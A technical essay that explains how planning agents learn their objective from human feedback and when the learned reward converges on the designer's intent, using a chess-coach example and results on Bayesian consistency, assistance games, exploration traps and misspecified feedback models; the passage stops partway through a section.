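# Planning agents that learn their objective as they act, and whether they converge on what the designer intends

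## How a planner and a reward modeller work together

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and scoring each one with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to an outcome. In most such programs, a person writes that rule before the program runs. Some designs leave the rule open and combine a planner, which searches for the highest-scoring actions, with a reward modeller, which keeps revising an estimate of what the designer (the person or group in charge) wants. The intended objective is the reward function that would rank outcomes as the designer wants, and the proxy objective is the function the planner actually maximises. The two may differ greatly at first, and whether they converge as the program runs depends a good deal on what was wrong at the start.

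Designers use a reward modeller because people are bad at writing reward functions. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) treats chess as an exception, since a reward of 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one and 0 for the rest fully captures what the player wants. Nobody can write such a complete reward function for running a business or looking after a household. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widely used method related to these designs, people judge samples of the program's behaviour and a reward model learns from their judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as a method in which a human sets the objective and refines it during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what the user wants ("What?")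 from learning how to achieve it ("How?"), with both processes running at once. It assumes that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a chess teacher sets up a strong engine to coach a beginner. The teacher is the designer, and the beginner is part of the environment in which the engine acts. The teacher wants instructive games, in which the beginner keeps meeting problems that are difficult but solvable. The engine's reward modeller starts with 90% of its probability on "win quickly" and 10% on "make the game instructive".

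Each turn begins with the coach observing the position on the board and how the pupil has been playing. The reward modeller then uses any new feedback to update its estimate of what the teacher wants. The planner searches for the move that does best under the new estimate, and the coach plays it. Finally, the teacher may mark one game as a better lesson than another, overrule a move or let it stand, and her reaction goes into the record for the next turn.

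In symbols, let θ stand for one candidate objective, rθ for its reward function, and h for the history so far. The set of all candidates is the hypothesis space. When feedback f arrives, Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(θ | h, f) ∝ P(f | θ, h) · P(θ | h)

The planner then picks the action a with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidates:

a = argmax Σθ P(θ | h) · E[rθ | h, a]

Dewey (2011) gave an early formal statement of this kind of agent in *Learning What to Value*, calling it a value learner. Dewey's value learner can learn and maximise any utility function unknown to it at the start, provided that its makers specify what counts as evidence about that function. In the notation above, this specification is the feedback model P(f | θ, h), which links what a designer wants to how she would choose, correct or rate. Bayes' rule does not supply the feedback model, so someone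 has to write it down or learn it from other data, and it can be wrong.

### Learning to play well and learning what to play for

Chess and checkers programs have learned from experience since the 1950s, but they do not learn their objective. The way they plan shows this most clearly.

A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those, down to some depth. Minimax search scores the positions at the tips of the tree and carries the scores back towards the root, assuming that at each fork the program takes the branch best for itself and the opponent takes the branch worst for the program. Engines such as Stockfish add alpha-beta pruning, which cuts off a branch once another line provably beats it. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree less evenly. It simulates many lines of play,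 favouring moves that have had few visits, that a neural network rates as likely and that have led to good positions on average. It then chooses a move based on how often it visited each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that in AlphaZero the network's move probabilities limit the tree's breadth and its position scores limit its depth.

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned how to score positions. The score was a weighted sum of 16 features drawn from a list of 38. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now got by looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Samuel kept one term, piece advantage, out of this process and fixed its sign by hand, because it was one of the instructions that defined the task. If that sign were reversed, the program would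 play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away.

AlphaZero learned far more, but its goal was just as fixed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It played against itself, and after each game the rules supplied a result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training pushed the network's value estimate v towards z and its move probabilities towards the choices the search made. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against that engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The definition of z never changed during training. A coach built this way would get steadily better at judging who is winning, but it could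 not learn from practice that the teacher wanted something else.

In this loop, the agent learns both a reward, which defines its goal, and the value of each position, which estimates how much of that reward lies ahead. A better planner improves the value estimates but does not by itself improve the learned reward.

### From a choice to a reward

To learn the goal, the reward modeller has to turn human behaviour into evidence. The usual tool is the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to choose the better option and sometimes slip, with slips rarer the more they would cost. If the designer picks option c from a set C, then

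P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · rθ(c)) / Σ exp(β · rθ(c′)), summed over every c′ in C

The parameter β stands for how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 the choices are random and carry no information; as β grows without limit the chooser never errs, and each choice strictly rules out any objective under which another option would have scored higher. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

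P(A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [rθ(A) − rθ(B)]))

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers many kinds of feedback besides explicit comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among the demonstrations the person could have given. Switching a robot off is a choice to have it stand still rather than do what it was about to do. For each kind of feedback, the modeller needs the set of options and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores behaviour, such as a path across a room, and cannot score a button press. The options are often implicit, and Jeon and colleagues point out that the modeller may therefore be wrong about what the person was choosing between.

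Suppose that for the chess coach, a quick win is worth 2 points under "win quickly" and 0 under "make it instructive", a long, instructive game is worth 0 and 2 respectively, and β is 1. One early game runs long because the pupil happens to defend well, and the teacher marks it as a better lesson than a quick win. She is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to make that choice if she wants instruction as if she wants quick wins, so the probability of "make it instructive" rises from 10% to 45%. A second such choice raises it to 86% and a third to 98%.

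After the first choice, the planner still prefers the quick win, whose expected reward is 1.10 against 0.90 for the instructive game. But if the coach can get one more comparison from the teacher before it plays, the expected reward of the next game rises to 1.76, because either answer would settle which game to play. A planner accounts for this gain only if its plans include future feedback. One that optimises for a fixed current estimate has no reason to ask. At the start, with 90% on "win quickly", a planner that looks one question ahead also assigns no value to asking, because neither answer would change its next game. It has to look two questions ahead to find the benefit. Van Roy illustrates the general point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie unsure of the king's reward function could have asked "are you really sure? even food?" before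 granting the wish.

### Assistance games

So far the designer has been a source of data. An assistance game makes her a player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the basic version as a game between a human H and a robot R, with these parts:

- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions
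- a set Θ of reward parameters, and one reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ) that both players share
- a starting distribution over pairs (s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. On every turn, the human and the robot observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's reward is therefore the human's actual reward, including the part the robot cannot yet work out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's probability distribution over θ, so the players can ignore the rest of the history. This result is one justification for building the reward modeller as a separate component that passes this distribution to the planner.

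The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function by observing a person who acts as if unobserved. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described two problems with it. Applied naively, it produces a robot that watches a person's morning routine and then tries to drink the coffee itself. The more serious problem is that people do, and should, behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them.

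The 2016 paper has an example that puts numbers on this. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If the human's θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with every θ equally likely would conclude from two staples only that θ is below one half. It would estimate θ at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each instead, the robot would infer that she was indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items and gain 4.1 from the robot's. The chess teacher has the same kind of reason to choose a glaring example over a typical one.

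In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace assistance games to the 2016 paper and to work from 2014 on "hidden-goal" decision problems. Their system extends AlphaZero's tree search to a reward that the program cannot observe.

### Four ways to start out wrong

The coach that favours quick wins has made the mildest possible mistake, which is to give the right hypothesis too little weight. In the example, three comparisons were enough to correct this because one of the games had run long. When both games are quick wins, both hypotheses predict that the teacher will choose at random, so her choice does not change the probabilities. A coach confident enough to play only quick wins can therefore keep its wrong weights indefinitely, however much feedback it receives.

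A worse case is a hypothesis space that doesn't contain the teacher's objective. Suppose the only candidates are "win quickly" and "win slowly", and neither involves instruction. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the teacher does. Her choices will push the modeller towards "win slowly", which predicts them poorly but better than "win quickly" does, and the coach will start dragging out won endgames. The modeller's probabilities will shift and then settle, as they would if it were learning successfully.

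Even with the right candidates, the modeller can misread the evidence, for example by setting β too high. With β at 3, one comparison moves the chess coach as far as three would with β at 1, so a careless click by the teacher does three times the damage. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows through experiments and proofs that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps.

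A reward modeller can also mistake means for ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) observe that people choose between fragments of behaviour partly for what the fragments will lead to, whereas the standard model assumes that people judge only what the fragments contain. They prove that if people's choices reflect what comes next, unlimited data on single-step comparisons will teach the modeller the value of each state instead of its reward. Van Roy gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. People approved of clips that headed up the ladder, and the trained program climbed to the top and stayed there. A chess coach with the same fault might learn that the teacher likes positions in which the pupil is about to spot a fork, and then keep the pupil in such positions for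 as long as the rules allow.

Misspecification covers both a wrong feedback model and a hypothesis space that lacks the intended objective, but it does not quite cover a designer who is herself mistaken. The teacher may be wrong about the world, as when she rewards games full of opening traps because she wrongly thinks traps teach beginners fastest. Or she may be wrong about what she wants, and discover after twenty lessons that she cares most about whether the pupil comes back. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a retrospective post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small formal model of the second problem. A person tries several options with unknown payoffs to find out which ones she likes, while an assistant tries to infer her preferences from those same early attempts, many of which are exploration.

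One could also call this a feedback-model error, and in principle a modeller could represent the designer's false beliefs and correct for them. I would keep the cases apart because the remedies differ. Better data on how people choose can correct a wrong β. In the case of the teacher and her opening traps, somebody has to find out what helps beginners. The basic assistance game excludes this problem by definition, because the human observes θ before the first move.

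### Three things "converge" can mean

In the weakest sense, the loop converges when its estimate, P(θ | h), stops changing or changes less and less. This doesn't always happen. Over the first 28 games of one test series, at least 20 different features held the largest weight in Samuel's scoring formula at some point, and an early version of his program oscillated in a way he compared to an electrical circuit with delayed feedback. An estimate can also settle without being good. *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel's draft epilogue to the project, records that this form of learning was fairly quick and soon reached a plateau. A later version with a richer scoring scheme looked promising until players well short of master strength found lines of play in which it did very badly. Samuel's weights described positions rather than a goal, but a reward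 model can stall in the same way.

The stronger claim is that the estimate converges on the intended objective, apart from differences that do not matter. Adding the same constant to the reward in every state, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of long-run strategies, so designers should not mind which version the modeller learns.

The third sense of convergence concerns the program's behaviour rather than its estimate of the objective. It is measured by regret, which is the reward the program would have collected had it known the intended objective from the start, minus the reward it did collect, both scored by that objective. Behaviour converges if regret per turn shrinks towards zero. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends regret to two players. Its "assistance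 regret" compares the reward the human and assistant collected together over T rounds with what the best pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have collected. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players under which the shortfall grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. However, this shortfall is measured against only a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

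A planner can behave well even when its estimate of the objective is wrong. If every instructive game that this pupil can play is also long, a coach that has settled on "play long games" may do as well as one that has understood the teacher, until it gets a different pupil. A planner can also behave terribly when its estimate is nearly right. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states: a resting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per time step, and a prize with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the resting state for a long time. The best strategy is to cross the stepping stone and take the prize whenever possible. Suppose the reward function is slightly wrong because it also includes a small, fixed share of each state's value. The stepping stone then gets a small positive reward because it leads to the prize, and it is the only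 rewarding state where the agent can remain. If M is large enough and the wait in the resting state is long enough, a planner that optimises this function perfectly will stay on the stepping stone for ever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average in that world.

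## Proofs of convergence when the intended objective is among the hypotheses

Suppose the chess teacher's engine starts out more confident than before, with odds of 19 to 1 for "win quickly" over "make it instructive". The right hypothesis then has a probability of 5%. When the teacher chooses between an instructive move and a quick winning one, she picks the instructive move with probability 0.8 if she wants instruction and 0.2 if she wants quick wins. With two hypotheses, Bayes' rule amounts to multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these probabilities. Each choice of the instructive move shifts the odds fourfold, from 19:1 to 19:4, then 19:16, then 19:64. After three such choices, "make it instructive" has a probability of 64/83, or 0.77.

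A teacher who wants instruction will still pick the quick win one time in five, and each of those choices shifts the odds fourfold the other way. The total shift depends on the lead of instructive choices over quick ones, which grows by 0.6 per comparison on average. A lead of three takes about five comparisons. After twenty, the expected lead of twelve corresponds to odds of almost 900,000 to 1 for instruction. By the law of large numbers, the lead grows without limit, so the probability of the true hypothesis tends to 1, which statisticians call Bayesian consistency. The starting weight matters little. Even if the odds had started at a million to one against instruction, a lead of ten would have overturned them, which takes about 17 comparisons.

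No lead is long enough if the true hypothesis starts at zero, because four times zero is still zero.

Game theorists call a positive starting weight on the truth a "grain of truth". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses ξ(h) for the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the average probability that the hypotheses give to the history h, weighted by their starting weights. Because the average includes the true hypothesis, ξ(h) is at least the true hypothesis's probability for h times its starting weight, which is 1/20 for the coach. The log-probability that the coach gives to its whole history can therefore trail that of a coach that knew the truth by at most ln 20, or about 3, however long its career. Over endless comparisons, the average shortfall per comparison approaches zero, so the coach's forecasts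 must become accurate, but only about the comparisons that the teacher actually gets to make.

### What the 2016 theorems establish

Games in which two cooperating players hold different information are in general extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the human's only private information is θ. Their proof introduces a coordinator who sees only what both players see. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem. The POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, each combining a world state with a value of θ. Every pair of strategies in the original game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same reward.

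The drawback is the number of rules, which reaches 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, with five human actions and ten candidate objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to try every rule. Since the human knows θ, the planner can work out what she would do under each θ, given the robot's planned responses. On a small cooking task with three possible recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her chance of taking each action depends on how good the available actions are.

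Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed apprenticeship, in which the human acts first and the robot then works alone. Once alone, the robot does best by planning for the average θ under its current beliefs. The paperclip example shows how far the human should depart from what she would do alone. If she makes two staples and the robot responds with 90, the total is worth 92(1 − θ) to her. If she makes one of each and the robot responds with 50 of each, the total is worth 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, making two paperclips is worth the same as making one of each at θ = 51/92, about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, whereas acting alone she would do so only at exactly 0.5. So if a robot responds as well as it can to a human who acts as though alone, as inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes she does, she can gain by acting differently.

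In Malik and colleagues' cooking task, the human wants either soup or a sandwich and cannot tell the robot which. In the optimal solution, she starts on the tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants the sandwich. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants the sandwich. The optimal pair always made the right meal, while pairs in which the human acted as though alone failed up to half the time.

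These theorems describe the best pair of strategies but do not prove that the robot's estimate converges on θ. In the paperclip example, a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 0.446, which is almost always enough to choose the right batch. The theorems also assume that both players can agree on their strategies before the human sees θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. They present machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" as a goal for future design.

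### How planning can stop the learning

The chess coach's odds shift fourfold only when the teacher has an instructive move to compare with a quick one. Suppose a game that suits the teacher is worth 2 points and any other is worth 0. At odds of 19 to 1 in favor of quick wins, the planner expects 1.9 points from a quick win and 0.1 from an instructive game. It therefore plays only for quick wins, so the teacher never gets to make the comparison and the odds stay at 19 to 1 permanently.

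In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this kind of trap exists for a "greedy" learner, which always takes the action that currently looks best. The learner has a finite set of hypotheses, including the true one, and sees a noisy reward after each action. Suppose the coach's teacher marks each game out of ten instead of comparing games. If she wants quick wins, she gives them 7 on average and instructive games 4. If she wants instruction, she still gives quick wins 7, because they are good chess, but gives instructive games 9. A coach that believes she wants quick wins will play for them and get the 7s it expected, so its marks never count against that hypothesis. Slivkins and colleagues call such a hypothesis a decoy, because it recommends an inferior action and correctly predicts that action's results. If a teacher who wanted instruction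 gave quick wins only 3, there would be no decoy, and a run of 3s would soon rule out the first hypothesis.

They proved that without a decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time. With a decoy, some starting data give the learner a positive probability of repeating the decoy's action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The proof also covers learners that receive other feedback along with the reward. In each round, the true hypothesis gains on a rival by at least a fixed amount on average if the two predict different results for the chosen action, and otherwise gains nothing.

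The guaranteed probability of getting stuck may be very small, but decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy learner fails in almost every instance of several standard families of problems, including those where reward is a linear function of the action. It can succeed where circumstances vary enough to make it try different actions. For instance, a coach with many different pupils would meet some whom it could not beat quickly, and would play instructive games by accident. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved similar failures for a wide range of short-sighted behaviour beyond strict greed. Their motivating case was customers who choose products from online reviews.

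A planner that weighs the future value of information can also fail to learn which action is best. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) traces this finding to Rothschild's 1974 study of the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Rothschild showed that when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, even the optimal strategy can fail to identify the best machine. He called this "incomplete learning".

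The coach example shows why. Suppose the coach can learn only by playing, and a single instructive game would settle the question. Playing that game lowers the coach's expected score by 1.8 points now. With 5% probability, the teacher wants instruction, and the coach then gains 2 points in every later game. With a discount factor γ, the expected gain is 0.1 · γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1.8 only if γ is above 18/19, or about 0.947. A coach that discounts more heavily will never play the instructive game, even though it would settle the question. That is the right decision on average if 5% is a fair estimate, but if the designer set that probability by mistake, she bears the loss in every game.

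Rothschild's result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the corresponding strategy without discounting does learn completely.

The same problem arises in self-tuning control, where a controller estimates an unknown parameter of a system while running it. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 and 1982 that such a controller may never identify the parameter's true value. A wrong estimate can predict every observation correctly as long as the controller takes only the actions that would be best if that estimate were right.

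In Keskin and Zeevi's example, a controller sets x and observes y = θx + noise, where θ is an unknown number. It estimates θ by least squares, sets x to the estimate minus 1, and repeats. If the estimate comes close to 1, x comes close to 0, and y is then almost pure noise. The next estimate hardly moves, so the next x is also close to 0. Keskin and Zeevi proved that, for any true θ, the estimate converges to 1 with positive probability and otherwise converges to the true θ. It converges to the true θ exactly when the sum of the squared controls, x₁² + x₂² + …, grows without limit. In their simulations, the true θ was 2.5, and the estimate ended up at 1 in 20% of 2,000 runs.

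### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is to sometimes take an action that the current estimate does not recommend. In 1952 Robbins proposed scheduling such experiments in advance. Suppose the coach plays an instructive game with probability 1/t at game t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the experiments never stop, yet their share of all games shrinks to zero. Overturning odds of 19 to 1 takes five comparisons on average, and the expected number of experiments reaches five at about game 83. By game 1,000 it is still only seven or eight.

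By then, however, the pupil has been given dozens of games of the wrong kind. A faster schedule would help if the coach is wrong about the teacher, but would waste more games if the coach is right. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration may be unfair because it burdens the current user for the benefit of later ones. It also complicates the system, and people who control their own choices may refuse to take part.

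Unlike the gambler at the slot machines, a planner that learns its reward can get information before it acts. The teacher could compare five pairs of made-up games before the first lesson, without the planner losing any reward. This takes some of her time, and it works only if she can judge a described game as well as one she has watched, and if the planner has no reason to avoid asking her.

Keskin and Zeevi proved that, in a fairly general class of problems, a controller can also avoid the trap, without deliberate experiments, by suitably limiting how much past data it uses. Even if the true value θ keeps changing, the estimate can still get stuck when θ fluctuates within a bounded range on one side of the trap.

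### When both players are learning

So far the teacher's behaviour has followed a fixed rule. If she and the coach adapt to each other, each has to learn about behaviour that keeps changing. Wyeth and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for such players, who may not know what game they are in. The theorem requires every player to be asymptotically optimal. This means that in every environment the player considers possible, the expected gap between the best it could still achieve and what its strategy will achieve shrinks to zero. Then, for any margin ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1.

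An agent that only maximises expected reward under its beliefs may fail the condition, for the reasons Rothschild found. Thompson sampling satisfies it. An agent using it draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. At odds of 19 to 1, the coach would play a run of instructive games on about one draw in twenty, and the teacher's reactions to those games would shift the odds.

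In an assistance game the robot has the further difficulty of not seeing the reward. A technical note on an online forum extends an earlier version of the theorem to this case. The robot's prior must include the true reward function, and the robot uses Thompson sampling to maximise the reward it expects under its current beliefs. The note then makes two assumptions:

- The human is asymptotically optimal.
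- The robot is teachable. If the robot's estimate of how well some strategy serves the human is wrong by more than ε infinitely often, then the human also falls more than ε short of her best infinitely often, because she is missing a chance to correct it.

Together these imply that the robot's estimates eventually become accurate, since an optimal human would not keep missing such chances. Both players then converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

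The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, by the note's own account. This assumption includes the claims that the human can correct every lasting error that matters, that the robot will respond in time, and that the correction is worth her effort. The first assumption is also demanding, because it requires near-perfect play from the person the robot is supposed to help.

The conclusion is fairly weak too. If the teacher prepares endgame exercises and the coach steers for endgames, it may be that neither would gain by switching to openings without the other, even if both would gain by switching together. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly notes that two agents using Thompson sampling need not end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Asymptotic optimality also compares an agent only with the best that is still possible. If the coach's experiments drove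 the pupil to give up chess in the first week, the coach could count as optimal from the second week on. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

### Adjusting the reward by gradient ascent

One convergence proof for a planner with a changing objective uses no hypotheses about the designer at all. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), start with a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead and follows a reward function with adjustable parameters, here called θ. After each action, the designer's own reward r arrives as a number. The algorithm then updates the parameters:

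θ ← θ + α(r · z − λθ)

Here z is a decaying record of which changes to θ would have made the recent actions more likely. The step size α gets smaller over time, and λ is a small pull towards zero that keeps the parameters bounded. If recent actions led to a high reward, the update makes them more likely in future. To compute z, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the reward function would alter the planner's choices. This calculation closely resembles planning.

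Sorg and colleagues proved that θ converges to a set of stable points, which are typically local optima of the designer's long-run average reward. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and an environment whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where the agent starts. The second condition rules out irreversible mistakes.

The agent therefore converges on a proxy objective that suits this particular planner and may look quite unlike the intended objective. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid of corridors, and the designer's reward is 1 per worm. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often cannot see as far as the next worm. It nevertheless reached the best possible performance once its reward function could also include a bonus for visiting places it had not been to recently. Other birds, which planned with a false map that left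 out the walls between corridors, also ended up behaving optimally, although learning took more than ten times as long. The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find the best optimum, and a local optimum can be poor.

The method works only if someone can supply the designer's reward at every step. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), who applied it to Othello in the follow-up *Strong Mitigation*, state that it assumes a known objective, unlike inverse reinforcement learning. In Othello the rules provide the reward, as they did for AlphaZero. The chess teacher would have to score how instructive each game was, move by move. If she could do that reliably, the engine would have little left to learn about what she wants, and the remaining problem would be planning.

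## Proofs about what happens when the hypotheses or the feedback model are wrong

Suppose the chess teacher cares about whether the pupil enjoys the games and comes back next week, not about quick wins or instruction. Neither of the coach's hypotheses includes enjoyment. Instructive games happen to be more enjoyable slightly more often than not, so she picks the instructive move in 60% of comparisons. The coach still assumes that she picks the kind of move she wants 80% of the time.

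Each choice therefore still shifts the odds fourfold, and the log odds for instruction grow by an average of (0.6 − 0.4) · ln 4, or 0.277, per comparison. After 50 comparisons, instruction has an expected lead of ten choices, which takes a coach that began at even odds to about a million to one in its favour. A coach that began at 19 to 1 against instruction reaches about 55,000 to 1 in favour, so both coaches become nearly certain of a false conclusion.

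### Where the estimate settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian learning without assuming that any hypothesis is true. He showed that under certain conditions the probability ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, on which hypotheses had positive prior probability, and on how the data actually arise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe this set as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution of the data.

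KL divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data on average. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all possible choices, where p is a choice's true probability and q is its predicted probability. For the teacher who picks the instructive move 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.105 for "make it instructive" and 0.382 for "win quickly". The difference, 0.277, is the rate at which the log odds grow.

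A hypothesis can predict the teacher's choices fairly well and still be a poor guide to action. She compares ordinary games, in which instruction and enjoyment are weakly correlated. A planner that searches for the most instructive game may choose hours of rook endgames, which the pupil hates.

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so detecting the problem requires a separate check. If the teacher wanted instruction and the feedback model were right, she would pick the instructive move about 40 times in 50, and the chance of her picking it 30 times or fewer would be about one in a thousand. Researchers have built robots that run a similar check on people's physical corrections. Such a check can show that something is wrong without identifying what is missing.

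The estimate may also never settle. Berk gave an example of this, and a version of it is easy to build with the coach. If the teacher picks each kind of move half the time, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the lead wanders like the tally in a long series of coin tosses. After 100 comparisons, a lead of about ten in either direction would be normal, so the coach would often give one hypothesis odds of a million to one. Given enough further comparisons, it would become just as sure of the other. A later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the probability does settle on a single point even though the model is wrong.

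Which hypothesis wins depends on the data, so a coach that chooses its own questions can affect the result. Suppose the teacher picks the instructive move 60% of the time in middlegames but 40% in endgames, where instruction tends to be tedious. A coach that asks mostly about middlegames will become certain that she wants instruction, and one that asks mostly about endgames will become certain that she wants quick wins. If one hypothesis were true and the feedback model were right, both coaches would move towards the same answer, provided their questions could distinguish between the hypotheses.

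### Separating wants from biases

The 60% figure may also arise because the teacher does want instruction but is less careful than the coach assumes. In the Boltzmann model, a drop from 80% to 60% corresponds to a β less than a third as large. The coach's conclusion would then be right, although the comparisons would look exactly the same. It seems natural to have the reward modeller learn the teacher's biases along with her wants, instead of fixing the biases in advance.

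Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, even if the machine knows exactly what she would do in every situation. The machine looks for a reward function and a way of choosing that together produce her behaviour. For any reward function, some way of choosing fits, because she could be following a fixed habit that ignores her wants.

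Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to point out that, whatever strategy the machine adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot rule this reward function out.

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule helps to choose between pairs, each consisting of what a person wants and how she acts on it. They measured a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits also generates the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than that behaviour. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from habit. In another, she is perfectly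 rational and wants to do whatever she does at every moment, including her mistakes. They argue that a sensible account of her wants and biases has to be longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

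They offer this last step as a conjecture, and the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. Their second argument does not require sensible explanations to be complex. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be changed by reversing both the reward function and the way of choosing, so that she now pursues what she likes least. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the old one.

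The Boltzmann formula contains only the product β · r, which does not change if both β and r change sign. A teacher who likes instruction and usually picks what she likes therefore makes the same choices as one who hates instruction and usually picks what she hates, and no comparison can shift the odds between them. Reward modellers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

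Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observation cannot establish it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on their paper, compares reward functions to scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and it does not matter which one people use to make predictions. But it matters a great deal which reward function an assistant uses, since acting on the reversed one means doing the opposite of what the person wants.

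None of this shows that reward learning must fail. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share assumptions of this kind. But even if the coach asks the teacher what she wants, it must assume that she answers sincerely and knows what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour.

### How much error a feedback model can tolerate

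No model of people is exact, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the chosen feedback model can distort the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. It measures the error in the model by the KL divergence between what people do and what the model predicts, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

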